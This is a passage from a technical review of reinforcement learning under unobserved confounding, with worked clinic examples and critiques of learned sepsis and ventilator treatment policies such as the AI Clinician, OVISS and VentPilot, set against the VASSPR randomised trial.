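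A second proxy can remove the rest. Suppose the clinic also records whether each patient arrives with a companion, as 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust patients do. These are the patients who got the high dose.

| Patient arrived | Slow | Not slow | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a companion | 500 | 800 | 69 |
| Alone | 800 | 2,900 | 51 |

The next step is to find a score h₁ for slow patients and a score h₀ for the others so that the scores add up to the number of reactions in both rows:

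500 h₁ + 800 h₀ = 69

800 h₁ + 2,900 h₀ = 51.

The solution is h₁ = 0.197 and h₀ = −0.037. These scores exaggerate the difference between slow and other patients by just enough to make up for the imperfect match between walking speed and frailty. They are not reaction rates, which can't be negative. Half of all the clinic's patients are slow, so the average score is (0.197 − 0.037)/2 = 8%, the true rate.

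This works only if, among equally frail patients, having a companion does not affect the risk of a reaction and walking speed is unrelated to both the dose and the companion. Both proxies must also depend on frailty. If walking speed depended on it only weakly, with 55% of frail patients and 45% of robust ones walking slowly, the scores would be 0.78 and −0.62. An error of one percentage point in the share of slow patients would then change the estimated rate by 1.4 points, compared with 0.23 before. If frailty had three levels that mattered, proxies with two values each would not be enough.

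*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2023) extends proxies to sequential problems in which the old policy depended on a hidden state. To correct for this confounding, its algorithm, P3O, uses recorded observations as proxies and estimates functions that serve the same purpose as the scores above. Limited data leaves these functions uncertain, so P3O is pessimistic and judges each policy by the lowest value that the estimates allow. If the proxies are valid and the data cover what the best policy does, the learned policy's loss relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories.

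### Starting an online learner from confounded records

Even a wide range may be useful to a clinic that can experiment. In the earlier example, a clinic that knew only the standard dose's 2% reaction rate could begin by giving the high dose to 3% of patients, because every high dose might have caused a reaction. With the worst-case bound of 51.2%, it could begin with 6%. With a Λ of 9, the bound is 12%, and the clinic could begin with 30%. It would then reach 400 high doses after about 1,300 patients, instead of the 13,000 needed at 3%, without exceeding the limit.

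Bounds on reward can also reduce exploration. If a treatment's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the learner never has to try it. For the remaining treatments, the learner can cap each optimistic estimate at the treatment's upper bound. *On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data* (Sharma, Basu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to reduce exploration further. If the bounds guarantee that some treatment has an average reward of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best treatment must do at least as well, so its rewards cannot vary much. The paper's algorithm, GLUE, therefore explores every treatment less. With a guarantee of 0.9, its long-run regret bound is about a quarter lower than a standard rule's. Guarantees below about 0.78 do not reduce exploration in this way.

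Sharma and colleagues derive their bounds from an assumption about outcomes rather than from Λ. Their example is a clot-dissolving drug that works very well within three hours of a stroke but can cause bleeding. If the records omit the time since symptoms began, the drug looks better than it would be in a region where patients take longer to reach a hospital. They assume that the doctors knew everything relevant and always chose the best treatment, and that the analyst knows roughly how much worse the alternatives could have been.

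Suppose the average outcome was 0.7, half of the patients got the drug, and every patient would have done worse by between 0.05 and 0.3 on the treatment they didn't get. Giving everyone the drug would then lower the outcomes of the other half by that much, so the overall average would be between 0.55 and 0.675. This range is 0.125 wide, compared with 0.5 without assumptions. The method allows the hidden cause to determine the treatment completely, which would require an infinite Λ, but it fails if doctors make mistakes.

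Tennenholtz and colleagues consider an online learner that can see features missing from the old records. In the clinic, the high dose's reaction rate is w₀ for robust patients and w₀ + w₁ for frail ones. One tenth of the recorded high-dose patients were frail, so the records imply

w₀ + 0.1 w₁ = 2.4%.

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the clinic starts to record frailty and finds that 1% of robust patients react to the high dose, it can calculate that w₁ is 14 points and the rate for frail patients is 15%, without giving any new frail patient the high dose. In general, records that contain L of the d features reduce the number of dimensions the learner has to explore from d to d − L.

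The old records don't contain the figure of one tenth. To estimate it, the clinic could record the frailty of new patients and ask doctors which dose they would have chosen for them. If the clinic's estimate were 15% instead of the correct 10%, it would calculate the rate for frail patients as 10.3% instead of the correct 15%.

### Causal Bellman bounds

The worst-case calculation also works step by step in a sequential problem. When the old policy took action a in state s, the record shows what a led to. When it took another action, a might have led to anything, so a lower bound assumes the smallest possible reward and the worst possible next state:

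Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · ( r̃(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ) + ( 1 − P(a | s) ) · ( r_min + γ minₛ′ V(s′) ).

Q(s, a) is a lower bound on the total reward from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. P(a | s) is how often the old policy took a in s, r̃ is the average recorded reward, and V(s′) is the highest value of Q in the next state. Replacing the minimum values with maximum values gives an upper bound. For a single decision, with reactions in place of rewards, the upper bound for the high dose is 0.5 × 2.4% + 0.5 × 100%, which is again 51.2%.

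Unlike the weights above, these bounds do not multiply over time, because the model draws a new hidden cause at every step. Frailty persists from one step to the next, so the guarantee would apply to the clinic only if the recorded state contained enough information about frailty.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the upper bound to speed up online learning. Reward shaping adds φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where φ(s) is a guess at how promising s is. The additions cancel over an episode except at its ends, so they change how fast the learner improves but not which policy is best.

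In one of their examples, a walking robot can be stable or unstable.

| Source of the value | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True best value | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of a skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Records of an unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Upper bound from both records | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Values taken directly from the records give the robot no incentive to become stable, or even penalise it for doing so. The upper bound is too high in both states but is correctly higher for the stable one. If there are several sets of records, each gives a valid upper bound, so the method uses the smallest.

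The experiments tested the method in four grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind blew it off course. The demonstrators could feel the wind but the learner could not. One demonstrator took a short route past lava, moving only when the air was still, so its records made that route look safe. In the three worlds with lava, the learner found the best policy faster with shaping based on the causal bound than with no shaping or with shaping based on the minimum, maximum or average recorded value. In the empty world, all the shaping methods did about equally well. But touching lava only reduced the reward by 1, and the method starts from optimistic values, so it does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

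Causal-DQN, the algorithm in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the lower bound instead and represents it with a neural network. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. They compared it with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, trained either on its own play of the masked game or on the demonstrator's play. The scores below are averages over five runs of a million steps.

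| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| All 12, relative to demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games and the other learners in all 12. A version of DQN with memory did no better than the plain one. Part of the gap comes from the short training, since DQN playing the masked games began to improve after about three million steps. The masks may also have helped, because in Pong they hid the score and the opponent, which a player can win without seeing, whereas the clinic needs to know who is frail. The opponent's position also carries over from one frame to the next, which violates the proof's assumption of a new hidden cause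 at each step. The algorithm also looks for the worst next state in a random sample, which may not contain it. The results show that the method learns well from these recordings, but they do not confirm the theoretical guarantee.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the upper bound to simulated robots. The tests hid one or more measurements from the learner, in 18 combinations across six tasks. All five learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One had no shaping, one had a memory, and three used shaping based respectively on the causal bound, conservative Q-learning and a reward function inferred from the data.

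| Robot and hidden measurement | No shaping | Memory | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| HalfCheetah, forward speed | 896 | 7,939 | 1,103 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 | 1,105 | 4,295 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 994 | 3,389 |
| Mean of 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Median of 18, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

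Causal shaping had a higher average than no shaping in 15 of the 18 combinations, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The other two shaping methods had relative means of 0.85 and 0.96. Memory hurt in some cases but helped greatly in a few others, presumably because past observations let the learner work out the missing measurement.

With continuous actions, any exact action has probability zero, so the bound's formula can't be applied directly. The practical method uses probability densities, averages over recorded actions instead of taking the best one, and searches for the best state only near the current one, so the result may not be a true upper bound. For reward shaping, this mainly affects how fast the agent learns, but a clinic could not use such an estimate to certify a dose.

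### Limits on harm and limits on spending

All these methods optimise a single reward or loss, and none enforces a separate limit on harm. Two kinds of confounded bandit seem to come closer to doing so, because one is risk-averse and the other has a budget.

Shen and colleagues take the risk-averse approach by bounding a treatment's CVaR, here the average reward in its worst cases. An online learner then uses the bounds to avoid treatments that cannot be best. They tighten the bounds by assuming the learner knows how common each value of the hidden cause is. For example, if the clinic knew that only 5% of its patients were frail, the same recorded rates would imply an upper bound of 7.3% for the high dose instead of 51.2%.

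Their test simulated a mobile app that recommends ways to cope with anxiety. The hidden cause was whether the user was moving, which affected how well each of two strategies worked. Over 15 runs, the causal bounds reduced the average regret and its variation. However, the CVaR covered the worst 75% of outcomes, so it was only mildly risk-averse. The only outcome measured was whether the strategy helped, so a strategy that usually helped but sometimes led to self-harm could still have scored well. To protect users, the learner would need to record self-harm as a cost and bound it separately.

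In *Confounded Budgeted Causal Bandits* (2024), Jamshidi, Etesami and Kiyavash study a learner with a limited budget for experiments. Observing the system costs 1, setting one of its variables costs more, and the learner stops when the budget runs out. It knows the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which and where hidden causes act. The effect of every possible intervention must also be identifiable from observations and the graph, which excludes the clinic's problem. In a simulation with six variables and intervention costs of 2 or 3, the algorithm's regret stopped growing within a budget of 2,500, while the regret of two competing methods kept rising.

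A spending budget does not account for harm to patients. If observing a patient costs 1 and assigning the high dose costs 2, a budget of 1,000 pays for 500 high doses, however many reactions they cause. These prices are given in advance, but the learner has to estimate the rate of harm, and confounding can distort that estimate. Replacing the price with the recorded reaction rate would not help, because the high dose would then appear less harmful than the standard one.

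One could limit harm by applying a worst-case bound to the cost as well as the reward. For example, the clinic could give the high dose to a randomly chosen share of patients and let doctors decide for the rest, making the random share as large as the upper bound on reactions allows.

| Assumed Λ | Upper bound for the high dose | Share picked for the high dose | True overall reaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
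| 3 | 4.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 52% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 12% | 26% | 4.0% |
| No limit | 51.2% | 4.9% | 2.9% |

The policy stays within the 5% limit if the assumed Λ is at least the true value of 9. With an assumed Λ of 3 or 5, the same calculation certifies a policy that exceeds the limit.

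## Learned treatment policies in intensive care

Intensive care units record vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses around the clock, which makes them an obvious place to try offline learning. Their records also have most of the problems described so far. Doctors act on impressions they never write down, a course of treatment involves dozens of decisions, and the outcome that matters most may come days later.

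Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that the organs get too little blood. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the best-known policy of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it on about 17,000 admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on about 79,000 from a separate American database. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm used 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The only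 reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

With so few states and actions, the team could estimate the transition probabilities by counting, then compute the best policy for the estimated model. It left out actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state. It evaluated the learned policy with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the importance weights instead of the number of records. The policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, in which intensive care doctors review a later study, calls the AI Clinician the most famous use of reinforcement learning in critical care.

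Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) raised three questions about such work in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*: whether the learner has all the variables that influenced the doctors, how much of the data supports the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Three members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the paper.

The effective sample size for evaluating a learned policy can be much smaller than the number of patients in the data. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour steps. If doctors' choices matched the learned policy 80% of the time at each step, only 1.8% of patients would have received the policy's treatment throughout. In a held-out set of 3,400 patients, that is about 60 people, and the estimate of the policy's value would depend mainly on how they fared.

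Confounding could explain the mortality pattern. If doctors raise the dose whenever a patient fails to respond, patients who got more than the policy recommended will have higher mortality even if the extra dose did no harm.

In their critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined what the policy would do for individual patients. A policy with a high average value can still make a recommendation that any doctor would reject, such as withholding a vasopressor while a patient's blood pressure is collapsing. Komorowski and colleagues published a longer explanation of their methods in the same year. Neither side could settle the dispute with the same records, because it was partly about information missing from them.

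### Measurements from after the decision

Averaging the state over a whole four-hour step causes a separate problem, because the average includes measurements taken after the doctor chose the dose.

Suppose 200 patients have dangerously low blood pressure at the start of a step, and doctors give a vasopressor to a random half. Pressure soon recovers in 60 of the treated patients and 20 of the others. Of the patients whose pressure recovers, 20% later die, compared with 60% of the rest. The drug therefore cuts mortality from 52% to 36%. But averaging blood pressure over the step puts the patients who recovered quickly in a different state from those who did not.

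| Average pressure in the step | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Low | 24 of 40 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

Within each recorded state, the drug seems to make no difference, because the state already reflects the drug's effect. A learner that compares actions within states would find no benefit in a drug that saves 16 lives per 100 patients. Held-out records would not reveal the mistake if the analyst had prepared them in the same way. Pairing each dose with the last measurements before it corrects the mistake, because it puts all 200 patients in the low-pressure state.

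In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues study the effects of temporal misalignment in sepsis treatment. Shorter time steps reduce the overlap between a dose and its consequences, but they also add decisions per patient, which makes importance weights larger. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared several step lengths and found that policies learned with steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

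Fixed time steps of any length also misrepresent when decisions happen. Doctors may adjust a dose after ten minutes and then leave it for five hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated trial, policies trained on data resampled to a regular schedule adapted poorly to irregular decision times. The usual retrospective evaluation could not detect this when the test data followed the same schedule. The paper warns that the resulting estimates could be used to justify a clinical trial too early.

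### A learned rule for vasopressin

In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin, a narrower decision than the one the AI Clinician addressed. Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor for septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine is not enough, but they do not specify exactly when.

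The data covered 14,453 patients already on norepinephrine in 232 American hospitals. The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients in California, checked it on another 628 from the same hospitals, and tested it on 10,217 from three other datasets. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule determined whether to start vasopressin based on a patient's basic characteristics and 14 measurements that changed over time, including norepinephrine dose, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

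The table below shows how the rule differed from the doctors in the three external datasets. The last four rows give medians when vasopressin started. The SOFA score measures organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
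| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The hour's difference in timing is small, and in the Boston data the rule started later than the doctors. The much larger change is that more than half of all patients would get a drug their doctors never gave them.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 held-out Californian patients, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). The researchers also compared hours in which the doctors' action matched the rule with hours in which it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) and of needing a machine to replace kidney function (odds ratio 0.47), but not with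 any change in the odds of needing a ventilator.

Few patients had been treated as the rule advised. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them, or 14%. If these counts refer to the external patients, there were about 500 others for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin and doctors never gave it. In that case, treatment matched the rule throughout for roughly 850 of 10,217 patients, or 8%, and an importance-weighted estimate for a deterministic rule relies on such patients. The Bottom Line adds that the method gives little weight to cases where the rule and the doctors disagree, which are probably the difficult ones.

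### What the reward favoured

The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival. A learner gets little guidance from one delayed reward, so Kalimouttou and colleagues also rewarded short-term signs of improvement. The Bottom Line lists the reward values.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour of survival | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
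| Low blood pressure reaches 65 mmHg within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

According to the review, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same on the first two rows as one who dies there after 44. A patient who dies can even score higher than one who recovers. Records end when a patient has recovered from shock, so someone who recovers after 48 hours gets 48 points for survival, while someone who stays in shock for 100 hours and then dies gets 80. Discounting at the study's rate of 0.99 per hour changes these totals to 38 and 56, but the patient who dies still scores higher.

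The short-term rewards also overlap in time. If a patient's SOFA score falls once and stays lower, each of the six hours before the fall can earn 3 points, for a total of 18, nearly as much as the penalty for a death. The score also depends partly on treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its cardiovascular component is based on vasopressor dose. The traditional version counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so adding vasopressin and reducing norepinephrine can improve the score without any organ recovery. The same substitution also earns the reward for a lower norepinephrine dose. A policy could therefore gain many points by switching drugs, even if the switch prevented no deaths.

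None of this proves that the learned rule is bad, and the comparison of agreement measured mortality as a separate outcome. But the result depended on the design. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the components of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour steps, the findings were no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no effect).

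### How agreement can mislead

The figure of 0.81 compares cases where the doctor agreed with the rule to cases where the doctor did not, and an hour in which neither started vasopressin counted as agreement. It therefore does not measure the effect of giving vasopressin early. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted by CHEST Physician, nevertheless said that the study shows better outcomes with an earlier start, though not that the algorithm beats clinicians.

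Agreement with the rule can also be associated with survival when the drug has no effect. Suppose 1,600 patients are split equally between well-staffed and overstretched units. Well-staffed units monitor patients more closely, so they follow the rule's timing more often and have fewer deaths.

| Unit | Agreed with the rule | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 150 deaths among 500 | 90 deaths among 300 |
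| Overstretched | 150 deaths among 300 | 250 deaths among 500 |
| All patients | 300 of 800 (37.5%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) |

Mortality is 30% in the well-staffed units and 50% in the others, whether or not the doctors agreed with the rule. Yet the odds ratio for all patients is 0.81, the same as in OVISS. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention closer attention as a possible reason for their result.

They tried several checks for such causes. One was the E-value, a form of sensitivity analysis, which gives the smallest strength that a hidden cause would need in order to produce the whole association. With RR as the risk ratio, turned over if necessary so that it is above 1, the formula is

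E = RR + √( RR (RR − 1) ).

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio roughly approximates the risk ratio. Here that gives 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, which matches the published figure. A hidden cause that made agreement 46% more likely and changed the risk of death by the same factor could explain the entire association. The formula gives 1.27 for the weak end of the interval, 0.91, so an even weaker cause could make the result statistically insignificant. A cause of this strength is plausible because there are no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it.

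After adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics in the largest external dataset, the team found an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. Another check tested whether agreement predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It did not, but this check could hardly reveal the problem in the example, because good staffing would prevent deaths in both odd and even hours.

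*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) found a similar association for a different rule in 155 patients at a single hospital. Under the protocol, doctors were to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and withhold it below that. Mortality was 30.6% among patients whose care followed the protocol and 52.6% among the others. After adjustment, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when care departed from the protocol.

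The make-up of the groups explains part of the raw difference. The published percentages imply that about 63 of the 98 patients in the first group never got vasopressin, which under the protocol means they never needed the threshold dose of norepinephrine. Their care followed the protocol because their shock was milder. Most patients in the other group reached the threshold without getting the drug. The study adjusted for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding could remain and draws no causal conclusion.

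### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Randomised trials had compared vasopressin with norepinephrine but had not settled when to start vasopressin. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, did not find lower overall mortality with vasopressin. Among the less severely ill patients in VASST, however, 26.5% of those on vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those on norepinephrine. This difference gave doctors a reason to suspect that they were starting vasopressin too late.

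The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR), run by Intermountain Health, compared two thresholds for adding vasopressin at thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each hospital alternated monthly between the two thresholds. It recommended adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine in one month, and 0.4 µg/kg/min in the next. Each hospital's first threshold was chosen at random.

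The trial included every adult on vasopressors for septic shock, and the analysis grouped patients by the month they arrived, regardless of the treatment they received. A patient's condition could not influence the assignment, which removes the confounding that affects agreement. Doctors could still depart from the threshold when they thought it right, so the trial measured the effect of a hospital's recommendation, including cases where doctors did not follow it.

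The results appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press (2026) reports in *Sepsis* that the trial enrolled 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in survival or other measures of recovery over 28 days. Slightly more patients in the early group developed cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood. Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2026) also reports in *Septischer Schock* that there was no benefit in mortality or other outcomes.

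VASSPR's result is evidence against a benefit as large as OVISS suggested, but a smaller one remains possible. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. With 3,959 patients, the trial would have had the same chance of detecting a fall of about 3.9 points. The researchers expected only 70% of patients to need doses of 0.1 or more, and assumed that the choice of threshold would not affect the rest. If an early start reduced the odds of death in that 70% by the ratio in OVISS, their mortality would fall from 40% to about 35%, or by 3.5 points across the whole trial. VASSPR would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting that, and less if many doctors ignored the recommendation.

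### Why OVISS and VASSPR could disagree

VASSPR tested fixed thresholds, not the learned rule. Half of the vasopressin starts under the rule came at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 or more, by which point the trial's early group should already have been receiving it. A quarter came at 0.08 or less, below the trial's lowest threshold for starting it. The rule also used time, lactate and organ failure. An early start might help some patients and hurt others, so a fixed threshold could have an average effect of zero even if a rule that distinguished between them would save lives.

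The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, which weakens this explanation because any advantage would have to come mostly from choosing the right hour. When doctors started vasopressin, they did so in the recommended hour only 14% of the time, so the records contain little direct evidence about that choice.

Another possible explanation is dilution. Some patients never reached either threshold, and some doctors made their own decisions. Both would shrink the difference between the trial's groups without making the drug less effective in those who got it. The hospitals also differed, and OVISS counted deaths in hospital while VASSPR counted all deaths within 28 days.

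Confounding probably explains much of the gap. This explanation requires only a moderate hidden cause, not an unusual interaction between patients and timing, and the association weakened when the analysis included hospital characteristics. Still, the trial cannot prove that the learned rule is useless. That would require a trial that randomises which patients' doctors see the rule's recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues also call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

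### Ventilator settings

VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. Its designers used offline reinforcement learning and incorporated the preferences of intensive care doctors. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the team developed the system on 3,002 adults at a hospital in Seoul, then tested it on 283 more at the same hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

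Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting for recorded differences. Fitted Q-evaluation, a separate method, also estimated a higher reward for VentPilot than for the doctors' decisions. However, this method can be badly wrong when a hidden cause lasts from one step to the next, as the clinic's ten-day plans showed.

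The outcome measure makes the extra days hard to interpret. Ventilator-free days usually count the days in a four-week period on which a patient is alive and breathing without a machine, and patients who die score zero. If survivors average 20 such days, a group with 25 percentage points fewer deaths will average five more days, even if ventilation was equally good in both groups. Nonalgorithmic suggests that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. A recovering patient needs routine settings, and a policy trained on past care will tend to recommend them. Finding the association at two hospitals does not rule this out, because patients who are easier to manage do better at both.

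VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and want further clinical evaluation of safety and usefulness.

### What the studies could show about harm

None of the three best-documented studies optimised a treatment policy under an explicit limit on harm.

| Study | Evidence | Harm it counted | Protection against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Past treatment | Death | Excluded rarely used actions |
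| OVISS | Past treatment | Death and signs of organ failure | No separate limit |
| VASSPR | Random assignment by hospital and month | Death and known side effects of vasopressin | Independent safety board |

The AI Clinician excludes rare actions, which addresses coverage but would not stop the policy from choosing a harmful dose that is common. According to The Bottom Line, OVISS lacked even this protection, because its learner could choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a given state. VentPilot uses doctors' preferences, which may steer a policy away from settings that doctors consider dangerous but do not set a maximum rate of injury.

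Vasopressin can have side effects, such as cutting off blood flow to the fingers or gut, that a learner could have treated as costs. Among de Nadal's 155 patients, 7.7% had damage to the fingers or toes from poor blood flow, and 23.9% developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A reward based on survival and organ failure would register these events only if they led to death or changed the other measurements. A rule that gives the drug to nearly three times as many patients could therefore cause many more of these events while its estimated reward rose.

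Adding these costs to past records would not guarantee safety. With 12 cases in 155 patients, the two-standard-error interval for damage to fingers and toes runs from 3.5% to 12%, so the hospital could not show that it was meeting a 10% limit. Confounding also affects the costs. In a small comparison within de Nadal's study, atrial fibrillation occurred in 47.4% of about 19 patients who got vasopressin below the threshold and 13.2% of about 38 who did not get it above the threshold. The drug may have caused the difference, or doctors may have started it early in patients who already had heart problems.

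Random assignment allowed VASSPR to measure harm without this ambiguity. An independent board reviewed safety every six months and could recommend changing or stopping the trial, a safeguard that retrospective evaluation cannot give a policy's future patients. But even a trial of this size has trouble detecting differences in rare events. If a side effect occurs in 2% of patients, a trial with about 2,000 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 1.25 percentage points. The trial would usually miss an increase from 2% to 2.5%, which would injure one more patient in every 200.
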